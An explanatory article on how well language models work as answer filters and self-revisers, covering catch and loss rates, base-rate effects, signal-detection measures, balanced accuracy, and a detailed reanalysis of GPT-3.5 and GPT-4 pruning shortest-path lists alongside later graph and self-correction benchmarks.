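# Catching errors and discarding correct answers: why larger and newer language models are not uniformly more reliable

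## What a filter can get wrong, and how to count it

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text and then writes replies to questions and instructions. Many of those replies contain mistakes, so developers also use the models to check answers. The model reads a question and a proposed answer, which may be its own or another model's, and judges whether the answer is correct. A checker can also reject correct answers, and one that rejected everything would catch every mistake. The number of mistakes caught is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a newer model is a more reliable checker than an older one.

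*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the model that produces an answer the solver and the model that judges it the verifier. A verifier can also be an ordinary program, including one that a language model wrote. A verifier becomes a filter when its verdict determines which answers are kept. Readers can still use a correct answer that is shown with a mistaken verdict, but they never see one that a filter removes.

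### Four outcomes

An answer is either right or wrong, and the filter either keeps it or removes it, which makes four outcomes. Suppose a solver produces 100 answers, 60 of them right, and a filter sorts them like this:

| | Filter keeps | Filter removes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the filter removes, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The loss rate is the share of right answers that it removes, here 15 of 60, or 25%. Each rate is calculated within a single row of the table, so neither depends on how many right and wrong answers the solver produced.

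Precision is the share of kept answers that are right. Here it is 45 of 53, or 85%, up from 60% before filtering. Recall is the number of right answers kept divided by the number there were to find. If the solver's 60 right answers were all of them, recall is 45 of 60, or 75%, which is 1 minus the loss rate. If there were 80 to find and the solver missed 20 before filtering, recall is 45 of 80, or 56%.

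Published papers use other, conflicting names for these rates. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a right answer as the "positive" case, so its true negative rate is the catch rate and its true positive rate is 1 minus the loss rate. *When Verification Fails* (2026) does the reverse, counting a wrong answer rejected for a valid reason as a "true positive" and a rejected right answer as a "false positive". It also counts a wrong answer rejected for a bad reason as a false positive, labelled a "lucky catch", although for a filter this is still a catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which is about models that judge the work of transaction agents, also treats the defect as the positive case. A "false positive rate of 10%" can therefore mean that the filter accepts a tenth of the wrong answers or that it rejects a tenth of the right ones, depending on the paper's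 definitions.

### When most answers are already right

Suppose the same filter is applied to a better solver, one that gets 95 answers out of 100 right. The filter still catches 80% of the wrong answers (4 of 5) and still discards 25% of the right ones (about 24 of 95). Precision rises from 95% to just under 99%, but the filter discards about six right answers for each wrong one it catches. Only about one in seven rejected answers is actually wrong, compared with about two in three for the weaker solver.

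This is the base-rate effect, where the base rate is the share of answers that were right before filtering. A filter removes more right answers than wrong ones when the ratio of right to wrong answers exceeds its catch rate divided by its loss rate. For this filter, that threshold is 80/25, or 3.2 to 1, which corresponds to a solver that is right about 76% of the time.

The same arithmetic has long applied to medical tests. *Interactive visualisation for interpreting diagnostic test accuracy study results* describes a blood test for bacterial infection that flagged 67 of 83 infected patients and cleared 143 of 149 uninfected ones. Of the 73 people it flagged, 92% were infected. Infection was rarer in a Swiss group of patients over 75, with 50 cases among 218 people. If the test flagged the same share of infected patients and cleared the same share of uninfected ones in that group, only about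 86% of the people it flagged would be infected.

Whether a filter catches more wrong answers than it discards right ones depends partly on the mix of answers it checks. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers. The models accepted 71% of the wrong ones. The researchers then ran an extra visual check on the accepted answers, which caught 23.9% of the wrong ones (2,809) and discarded 12.1% of the right ones (1,064). These figures imply that the accepted pool held about 11,800 wrong answers and only 8,800 right ones. On 100 answers of which 90 are right, a check with the same two rates would catch two or three wrong answers and discard about eleven right ones.

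As solvers improve, a filter has to improve too just to remain as useful, but there is evidence that its catch rate falls. Zhou and colleagues paired 15 models as solvers with the same 15 as verifiers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from the weak solver Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger solvers made fewer surface errors, and their wrong solutions were more internally consistent. Verifiers also accepted right answers somewhat more often when a strong solver wrote them, which partly compensates for the lower catch rate. But with a 17% catch rate and a pool that is 95% right, a filter removes more right answers than wrong ones unless its loss rate stays below about 0.9%.

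### The ratio rule

A single number often stands in for all of this, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. An experiment of 2023, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struck wrong paths from a list, used it under the name "comparison ratio". What a filter does to this ratio follows directly from the two rates. Start with W wrong answers and R right ones. The filter leaves W × (1 − catch rate) wrong answers and R × (1 − loss rate) right ones. Divide one by the other:

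new wrong-to-right ratio = old ratio × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − loss rate)

In the first example the old ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying it by 0.20/0.75 gives 0.18, which matches the ratio of 8 wrong to 45 right answers in the table.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the same rule in inverted form, for the odds of being right. Acceptance multiplies those odds by the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, divided by the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Here the factor is 0.75/0.20, or 3.75. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a factor of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The rule always holds on the pool where the two rates were measured, because there it is just counting. Applying those rates to a different solver assumes that the verifier's errors do not depend on who wrote the answer, and the 68% and 17% above show how badly that assumption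 can fail.

The rule also shows what the ratio leaves out. Only the quotient of the two terms matters, so a filter can earn the same ratio by catching a few more mistakes or by throwing out nearly everything. Take three hypothetical filters and 1,000 answers, 600 of them right:

| Filter | Catch rate | Loss rate | Right kept | Wrong kept | Wrong-to-right ratio | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
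| Lenient | 76% | 10% | 540 | 96 | 0.18 | 85% | 90% |
| Middling | 80% | 25% | 450 | 80 | 0.18 | 85% | 75% |
| Harsh | 96% | 85% | 90 | 16 | 0.18 | 85% | 15% |

The harsh filter has by far the highest catch rate, but it discarded 510 of the 600 correct answers. Precision doesn't show this loss either, because precision expresses the same ratio in another form.

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports how two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model judged their own solutions to 500 competition mathematics problems. The 8-billion-parameter model got 295 right, then rejected 135 of its 205 wrong solutions and 29 of the right ones. The 70-billion-parameter model got 385 right and rejected none of them, but it also rejected only 15 of its 115 wrong ones. If each model had discarded the solutions it rejected, the small one would have kept 266 right and 70 wrong solutions, and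 the large one 385 right and 100 wrong. The wrong-to-right ratio is 0.26 in both cases. The large model matched the small one's ratio despite rejecting few of its wrong solutions, because it had produced fewer of them to begin with.

Losing correct answers matters less in the common setup where a system asks the solver for a new answer after each rejection until one passes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that in this setup "rejected correct answers cost throughput, not precision". Lu and colleagues have this use in mind when they measure "verifier gain", which is precision minus the solver's own accuracy. All three filters in the table have a gain of 25 points, but the lenient one needs about 1.6 attempts per accepted answer and the harsh one about 9.4. If the answers form a fixed list, such as the bugs a reviewer has found in a piece of code,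 the system can't make new attempts to replace what the filter removed.

### Strictness and discrimination

A filter's catch rate can rise because the filter becomes stricter or because its discrimination improves. Consider a filter that gives every answer a suspicion score and rejects those above a cutoff. Wrong answers score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of right answers. Lowering the cutoff makes the filter stricter, so it catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. If the scores overlap less, the filter discriminates better and can catch more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

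Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, gives each of these a formula. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to models deciding whether to act. If a rejected wrong answer counts as a hit and a rejected right answer as a false alarm, their equations become:

discrimination: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(loss rate)

cutoff: c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(loss rate)]

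The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A lower c means a stricter filter. The filter in the first example has a d′ of about 1.5. The table compares the results it could achieve at other levels of strictness with those possible for a filter with a d′ of 2.5.

| Loss rate | Catch rate at d′ = 1.5 | Catch rate at d′ = 2.5 |
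|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 80% |
| 10% | 59% | 89% |
| 25% | 80% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |

Strictness changes down a column of the table and discrimination changes across a row. If an old filter catches 80% of errors and its replacement catches 94%, the new one may be much better, or it may be the same filter with a lower cutoff that discards half the right answers. Distinguishing these cases requires the loss rate, which is the share of right answers a filter discards.

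A model's strictness seems to be more like a setting than a measure of ability. Dong and colleagues tested 44 openly available models on whether using a given tool made sense in a given situation, which is a different task from checking answers. Within a family of models, sensitivity (their word for discrimination) generally rose with size, but the cutoff followed a less regular pattern. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, had cutoffs on opposite sides of neutral, with the earlier one biased against using the tool and the later one biased toward it. The researchers could also shift the cutoff by adjusting a model's internal activations, or by training it on its own adjusted outputs, and the training did not significantly change sensitivity. If filters behave in the same way, a new release could catch more mistakes than the old one only because its cutoff had moved.

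Prompt wording can have a similar effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 judge designs had accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3%, while the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one.

Verifiers in use differ widely in how often they accept wrong answers and reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of earlier measurements, cites a specialised mathematics model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. It also cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The specialised model is clearly stricter on these figures, but it is hard to say whether it is also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The figures come from different test sets, and the wrong answers in the specialised model's set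 were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural mistakes.

Calculating d′ from a single pair of rates also assumes that the two groups of scores have equal spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a way around this, which is to ask the model for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. Each confidence level then serves as a separate cutoff with its own catch and loss rates, and together these rates form a curve.

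### Balanced accuracy

Plain accuracy is a poor single score for ranking filters. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives the simplest case. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate. A checker that rejects everything can also score well when the questions are hard. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the small Llama model solved one and then rejected all 30 of its solutions. Its verdicts were nearly 97% accurate (29 out of 30), even though it discarded the only correct solution.

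Balanced accuracy is the mean of the catch rate and 1 minus the loss rate. A filter that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% and a loss rate of 100%, so it scores (100 + 0)/2, or 50%. A filter that accepts everything scores (0 + 100)/2, also 50%, and one that tosses a coin averages 50%. *VerifierBench* (2026) rescales balanced accuracy so that 50% becomes 0 and a perfect verifier scores 100. The lenient, middling and harsh filters all left the same wrong-to-right ratio, but their balanced accuracies are 83%, 77.5% and 55.5%.

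Balanced accuracy does not, however, show whether a filter flags too much or too little. Dong and colleagues found two models with almost the same score on a test of when to call a tool, 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, many of them wrongly. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of checking steps in difficult mathematics, therefore also reports the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy's two components, which drops sharply when either is low. The large Llama model above, which catches 13% of errors and rejects nothing correct, scores 56.5% on balanced accuracy but only 23% on the harmonic mean.

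*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing judges that estimate how often models misbehave. In one of its examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A flags 63 of the violations and 133 acceptable responses. Judge B flags 47 of the violations and 69 acceptable responses. B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. The paper's argument for A is sound for estimating how common violations are, because a judge shrinks the true difference between two models by a factor that depends only on the share of violations it flags and the share of acceptable responses it flags, and A shrinks it less. If the judges were filters, A would catch 16 more violations than B and remove 64 more acceptable responses. A still scores higher on balanced accuracy because acceptable responses are eleven times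 as common in this pool, so each one counts for an eleventh as much as a violation. Someone running the filter may weigh the two errors quite differently.

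## Striking wrong paths from a list: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The "comparison ratio" comes from an early test, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Graphs* (Liu and Wu, 2023). Liu and Wu described a network to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, and asked for every shortest route between two points. They then gave the models the finished lists and asked them to remove the mistakes. The number of correct routes is known exactly, so researchers can count the correct routes a model missed or removed as well as the wrong ones it kept.

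### The task

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, called edges. For example, a graph might have five nodes, A to E, and six edges: A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D, B–E and E–D. The shortest paths from A to D are A-B-D and A-C-D, with two steps each. A-B-E-D is also a path, but it takes three steps. A-D would be shorter, but no edge joins A to D. A wrong answer can therefore be too long or use an edge that doesn't exist.

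Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, solves this task without error. It starts at A and marks the nodes one step away (B and C), then the unmarked nodes one step from those (D and E). It then works backwards from D through nodes that are each one step closer to A, which gives both paths.

Liu and Wu generated 50 graphs at random so that the models could not have seen them in training. Each graph had 20 to 50 nodes and 50 to 500 edges. Each prompt listed the nodes and edges as plain text and named a start node and an end node. The percentages in the paper imply that the 50 graphs had 434 shortest paths in total, or nearly nine per graph.

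The paper includes one typical answer, for a graph of 36 nodes. The answer describes breadth-first search and then lists about a dozen paths from node 8 to node 22. The first has three steps and the others have between four and sixteen. All shortest paths between two nodes have the same length, so if the first path is valid, all the others are wrong. Several pass through node 17 twice, which no shortest path can do.

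### What the models listed and what they removed

GPT-3.5 listed 917 paths, of which 107 were right and 810 wrong. GPT-4 listed 245, of which 124 were right and 121 wrong. Most of GPT-4's improvement came from listing 689 fewer wrong paths, as it found only 17 more right ones. There were 434 paths to find, so GPT-4's 245 answers would have covered only 56% of them even if every answer had been right.

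Liu and Wu then sent the second prompt. GPT-3.5 checked its own lists, and GPT-4 checked both GPT-3.5's lists and its own.

| Lists | Checker | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | Catch rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 107 | 810 | 107 | 806 | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 107 | 810 | 83 (4 new) | 144 | 82% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 124 | 121 | 93 (1 new) | 48 | 60% | 26% |

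GPT-4 added five paths while checking, all of them correct, which must be excluded before calculating the loss rates. Its check removed 28 of GPT-3.5's 107 correct paths and 32 of its own 124.

GPT-3.5 was almost useless as a filter. It removed four wrong paths out of 810, and it kept every right path only because it rarely removed anything. GPT-4 was much stricter and could tell right from wrong to some extent, since it removed a far larger share of the wrong paths than of the right ones. Its discrimination (d′), calculated with the signal-detection formula, was about 1.6 on GPT-3.5's lists and 0.9 on its own lists. GPT-3.5 removed too few paths for a comparable estimate.

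GPT-4's loss rate was the same on both sets of lists, so the difference in discrimination comes from its catch rate, which was 82% on GPT-3.5's lists and 60% on its own. GPT-4 may have been worse at catching its own mistakes, or GPT-3.5's mistakes may have been easier to catch. A path that visits a node twice, or is five times as long as its neighbour on the list, can be ruled out without looking at the graph. Liu and Wu did not have GPT-3.5 check GPT-4's lists, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

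GPT-4's check made GPT-3.5's lists much cleaner, but asking GPT-4 the original question still produced better lists. The checked lists had 83 right paths and 144 wrong ones, while GPT-4's own unchecked lists had 124 right and 121 wrong.

### Did the check improve GPT-4's own lists?

The answer depends on the measure. The comparison ratio and precision both improved, while recall got worse. A common way to combine precision and recall is F1, their harmonic mean:

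F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a list of answers, F1 simplifies to twice the number of correct answers listed, divided by the sum of the number listed and the number there were to find. If a model answers the small example above with A-B-D, A-B-E-D and A-D, it has listed three paths and found one of the two correct ones. Its F1 is 2/(3 + 2), or 40%.

| | GPT-4's lists, unchecked | After GPT-4's check | GPT-3.5's lists, unchecked | After GPT-4's check |
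|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-to-right ratio | 0.98 | 0.52 | 7.57 | 1.73 |
| Precision | 51% | 66% | 12% | 37% |
| Right minus wrong | 3 | 45 | −703 | −61 |
| Recall | 28.6% | 21.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| F1 | 36.5% | 32.3% | 15.8% | 25.1% |

On GPT-3.5's lists, four of the five measures improved and only recall fell. On GPT-4's own lists, F1 fell as well. This happened because removing answers raises F1 only if the share of right answers among those removed is below half the current F1. For GPT-4's own lists, that threshold was about 18%, and the check shortened them by 104 paths, of which 31 (30%) were right. For GPT-3.5's lists, the threshold was about 8%, and the check shortened them by 690 paths, of which only 24 (3.5%) were right.

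F1 also builds in a view of how much a missed answer matters, so it is no more neutral than the ratio. It is more direct to compare the harm a wrong path does with the good a right path does. GPT-4's check of its own lists removed 73 wrong paths but lost a net 31 right ones. That is a good trade if one wrong path does more than about 0.42 times as much harm as one right path does good. For GPT-3.5's lists, the break-even point was only about 0.04. If a person will act on the list without checking it, both checks were probably worth running. If the list goes to a program that can test each path against the edges, wrong paths do very little harm and it would be better to keep everything.

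Liu and Wu report that GPT-4 discarded "a substantial proportion of accurate responses" and that its recall, which they call the correct ratio, fell markedly. But their abstract mentions only the ability to correct errors.

### Larger graphs and longer lists

Liu and Wu also asked the models to list all shortest paths in graphs of different sizes, each with about half of the possible edges. This test had no checking step, so the results reflect only what the models listed. The F1 scores and the number of paths to find can be calculated from the paper's counts and percentages.

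| Nodes | Paths to find | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong | GPT-3.5 F1 | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-4 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 18 | 6 | 57% | 32 | 0 | 90% |
| 15 | 40 | 13 | 7 | 43% | 36 | 2 | 92% |
| 20 | 44 | 13 | 282 | 8% | 25 | 3 | 69% |
| 25 | 60 | 33 | 335 | 15% | 24 | 0 | 57% |
| 30 | 79 | 44 | 359 | 18% | 27 | 28 | 40% |
| 35 | 76 | 35 | 2,668 | 3% | 18 | 197 | 12% |

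At 25 nodes GPT-4 has a comparison ratio of 0, the best possible, because it listed no wrong paths. It also missed 36 of the 60 right ones. A model that listed only one right path would have had the same ratio. GPT-3.5 has a ratio of 10.15 in this row, yet it found nine more right paths than GPT-4. GPT-4 still has the higher F1 here and in every other row, which seems reasonable given that about ten out of every eleven paths on GPT-3.5's lists were wrong. GPT-4 found more right paths up to 20 nodes, but from 25 nodes upwards GPT-3.5 found more in every row, though its lists were enormous.

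Those enormous lists dominate any ratio that pools the answers. Over all six rows, GPT-4 listed 162 right paths and 230 wrong ones, or 1.42 wrong paths for each right one. But 197 of the wrong paths came from the graphs of 35 nodes, and without that row the ratio falls to 0.23. Leaving out the same row lowers GPT-3.5's ratio from 23.4 to 8.2.

Larger graphs are harder, so some of this is a real effect of size. A second table in the paper suggests how much is chance. It keeps the graphs at 25 nodes and varies the share of possible edges, so its 50% row repeats the conditions of the 25-node row above. This time GPT-3.5 found 37 of 68 paths, and its recall was almost unchanged (54%, compared with 55% before). But it listed 1,828 wrong paths instead of 335, and its comparison ratio rose from 10.15 to 49.41. GPT-4's recall went from 40% to 41%, and its ratio from 0 to 0.14.

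Liu and Wu do not give the number of graphs in each row, but it was probably small. In a 25-node graph with half of all possible edges, two nodes have 23 possible midpoints, each with a one-in-four chance of connecting to both. That makes nearly six two-step paths on average, so 60 or 68 paths would correspond to ten or twelve graphs if the chosen pairs had no direct link. With so few graphs, one or two answers that list hundreds of paths could account for a difference of this kind.

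The same problem affects the 82% catch rate, because it pools all 810 wrong paths. If a few of GPT-3.5's lists were very long and GPT-4 cut them down, those lists alone could make the rate high. Averaging the catch rates of individual lists would reduce this effect, but the paper gives only totals.

### Prompts, text limits and sample size

The second prompt asked the models to remove inaccuracies, which implies that there were some. This may make a model stricter than a neutral question would, so GPT-4's loss rate might have been lower if Liu and Wu had asked whether each path was correct. The wording alone can't explain GPT-4's losses, since GPT-3.5 received the same request and removed almost nothing.

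Another part of the study shows how easily an example in the prompt could change these models' answers. Liu and Wu asked whether one node was a two-step neighbour of another, and the right answer was yes in 87.2% of cases. With no example in the prompt, GPT-4 was right 88.4% of the time, barely more than if it had always answered yes, and GPT-3.5 was right 80.8% of the time. With one worked example, switching from an example whose answer was yes to one whose answer was no lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 91.2% to 73.2% but raised GPT-3.5's from 66.0% to 85.2%.

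For three-step neighbours, where most of the right answers were no, the same change of example raised GPT-4's accuracy slightly, from 78.0% to 81.6%, and lowered GPT-3.5's from 75.2% to 62.8%. We would expect this if the example had shifted GPT-4's cutoff toward no and GPT-3.5's toward yes. The paper reports only accuracy for these questions, so we can't separate strictness from discrimination to confirm this.

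Liu and Wu also suspected that some of the checking prompts exceeded GPT-4's length limit, and that GPT-4 left those lists unchanged. If so, the table understates both GPT-4's catch rate and its loss rate on the lists it did check. The longest lists were the most likely to exceed the limit and also had the most wrong paths, so the table would understate the catch rate more than the loss rate.

The loss rates come from a small sample. If the paths were independent, 28 losses out of 107 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because the paths come from only 50 answers. It is fairly safe to conclude that GPT-4 removed a sizeable share of right paths in this task, but the 26% figure is not a reliable estimate for other tasks or models.

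A short program can filter shortest paths without a language model. It checks that every edge exists and compares each path's length with the true minimum, which gives a catch rate of 100% and a loss rate of 0%. This makes the task easy to score, but the models' result is more useful as a worked example of filtering than as advice about routes.

### Graph tasks since 2023

Researchers have since given newer models similar problems, though mostly to test whether they can find answers rather than remove wrong ones. The biggest change came with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. In *GraphWalk*, Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026) tested OpenAI models on ten mazes, each a ten-by-ten grid with half of its cells blocked and a route of at least 15 steps. Any valid route counted, not just the shortest. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, successors to GPT-4 that don't reason this way,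 each solved one maze. The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini solved all ten.

GPT-4.1 also solved all ten mazes when it could call a tool that revealed the open cells next to its current position. With the same tool, GPT-4o solved six and the smaller GPT-4o-mini solved eight, though ten mazes are too few to rank those two.

Graphs of the size that Liu and Wu used are no longer hard for the best models. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) set nine single-answer tasks, such as finding the length of the longest shortest path in a graph. On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, the open reasoning model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking averaged 97% when scored on its most common answer over several attempts. Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length, averaged 8%. Most models fell below 50% on graphs of more than 120 nodes.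 The reasoning models often checked their own work, but Zhang and colleagues found that this rarely made the answers more accurate.

Models can avoid much of the difficulty with large graphs by writing a program. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on *GraphGym*, a set of 202 graph tasks. Working in text alone, the older model Qwen2.5-72B got 31.7% of answers exactly right on graphs of 10 nodes and 0.5% on graphs of 10,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that classic graph problems may be close to solved for models that can write code, because standard software libraries already contain the algorithms. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025) tested this directly on the lengths of shortest paths. A model that wrote code to query the graph predicted every length correctly. A model that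 saw only the nodes within two steps of the start was perfect for paths of one or two steps but failed on longer ones, because the target was not in its prompt.

Language models can still make mistakes on harder problems when they use code. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the reference solutions for their benchmark, which includes tasks that combine up to four problems. About 20% of the programs contained errors that people then had to find.

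Listing every answer has remained harder than finding one. *LogicGraph* (2026) tested models on logic problems with several valid lines of reasoning. The top models almost always found one but did much worse at finding the rest, and the share they found fell as the number of valid solutions grew. GPT-4's low recall in 2023 was a similar failure, although proofs and paths differ too much for the scores to be compared.

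The closest recent match to Liu and Wu's listing task is GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark unrelated to the maze study. The prompt contains a very large graph, and the model must list every node exactly a given number of steps from a starting node. This is the outward half of breadth-first search, without the paths. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published these F1 scores in June 2026 for prompts of up to 256,000 and 1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read:

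| Model | F1, 256,000 tokens | F1, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% |

An F1 of 91.1% is possible only if precision and recall both average at least about 84%. GPT-4's recall in 2023 was under 29%, on graphs with no more than 500 edges. Listing nodes is simpler than listing paths, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it. The models in the table are harder to compare with each other, because the GPT-5.5 scores come from OpenAI, while Anthropic changed the scoring for its own models so that an empty answer earns full marks when there is nothing to find. In that case the F1 formula gives zero divided by zero, which the published version of the benchmark counted as a failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released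 in September, does not include GraphWalks among its long-context tests.

F1 also doesn't show whether a model listed too much or too little, so Anthropic also published a breakdown for DeepSearchQA, a test in which models search the web to compile complete lists. Claude Mythos 5 had an F1 of 94.2%. It gave exactly the right list on 87.0% of questions, found everything but added wrong answers on 3.8%, and was entirely wrong on 3.2%. On the remaining 6% or so, its lists were presumably only partly right. The older Mythos Preview had almost the same F1 (94.4%) and added wrong answers to an otherwise complete list slightly more often (4.7%). Both differences are within the margin of error.

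## Models revising their own answers

GPT-4 removed paths from its own lists without replacing them. In many other systems, the model reconsiders its answer and gives a final one, which may be the same or different. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside help, such as a search result or a hint about whether it was right. "Self-revision" is a more neutral name, since the model can also change a right answer to a wrong one.

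*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to fix wrong ones. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects. The spoil rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong, which corresponds to a filter's loss rate. The fix rate is usually lower than the catch rate, because a model can notice a mistake and then replace it with another mistake.

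### Five models on hard reasoning questions

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers. For logic puzzles and word games, they gave the model its answer back and told it to check the answer and either keep or change it. For longer reasoning questions, they added a step in which the model wrote a critique of its first answer before giving a final one.

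One of the tests was the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Stav and colleagues give each kind of change as a percentage of the whole test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from wrong to right on 4.0% of the questions and from right to wrong on 2.9%. Since it had 84% right at first, it fixed 4.0/16, or 25%, of its wrong answers and spoiled 2.9/84, or 3.5%, of its right ones. The same conversion for all five models gives this table:

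| Model | Right at first | Fix rate | Spoil rate | Fixes per spoiled answer | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.8% | 12% | 35% | 0.9 | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 1.0 | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 11% | 8% | 2.2 | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 27% | 23% | 1.6 | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 1.4 | 85.1% |

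Flash Lite is a lighter model than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, despite its higher version number. It corrected 1.6 wrong answers for every right answer it changed to a wrong one, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and its accuracy rose by more. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrected about the same share of its wrong answers and spoiled a far smaller share of its right ones. Its ratio was lower only because it started with 16 wrong answers per 100, while Flash Lite started with 58. If Gemini 3 Pro Preview had started with Flash Lite's mix of right and wrong answers and revised them at its own rates, it would have corrected about ten answers for every one it spoiled.

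The stronger model spoiled 11 of its 315 right answers and the weaker model spoiled 39 of 168, a difference too large to be chance. The stronger model's fix rate is much less certain. It fixed 15 of only 60 wrong answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 38%. These counts fit a test of 375 questions rather than the planned 400, probably because Stav and colleagues left out questions on which a model returned nothing. On the open-ended part of BBEH, the stronger model again spoiled a far smaller share of its right answers (0.5% against 25%), but it also fixed a smaller share of its wrong ones (9% against 24%).

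### The break-even point

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on the two rates and on how many answers were right to begin with. Call the starting accuracy a, the fix rate f and the spoil rate s. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so the model gains (1 − a) × f and loses a × s:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

This is positive only when

f / s > a / (1 − a)

Yang and colleagues give the formula for accuracy after revision. Reitich (2026) states the inequality explicitly in *Correction and Corruption* and notes that the required ratio of fix rate to spoil rate rises steeply with accuracy, from more than 3 at 75% accuracy to more than 19 at 95%. The next table gives the required ratio at three accuracy levels and applies the two Gemini models' BBEH multiple-choice rates.

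| Right at first | f / s must exceed | Change with Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rates | Change with Flash Lite's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +10.8 points | +1.8 points |
| 90% | 9 | −0.6 points | −18.2 points |
| 97% | 32 | −2.6 points | −21.7 points |

If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and then fixes all its mistakes when revising, its accuracy still falls if it changes more than 3.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If it fixes only a quarter of its mistakes, its accuracy falls if it changes more than about 0.8% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

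The last two columns assume that a model keeps the same rates on an easier set of questions, which it probably wouldn't. Reitich tested a similar assumption on arithmetic problems, with one model re-solving each problem after reading another's solution. Rates estimated over all difficulty levels predicted final accuracy to within about one percentage point on the same mix of levels, but the predictions were off by seven points on average when the problems all came from one level.

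Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when a equals f / (f + s). This break-even accuracy is about 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on BBEH multiple choice and 54% for Flash Lite. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same expression for the accuracy a model approaches on a question when it revises repeatedly and f and s stay constant. Repeated revision would then raise accuracy that started below this level and lower accuracy that started above it.

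A newer model can lose accuracy by revising its answers while an older one gains, even when their ratios of fix rate to spoil rate are almost the same, because the newer model's break-even point is higher. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo revise their answers by asking each question again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.0% and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. The ratio was 7.7 (33.8/4.4) for GPT-3.5 Turbo, above the 4.3 it needed to break even, and 7.5 (23.9/3.2) for GPT-4 Turbo, below the 14.6 it needed.

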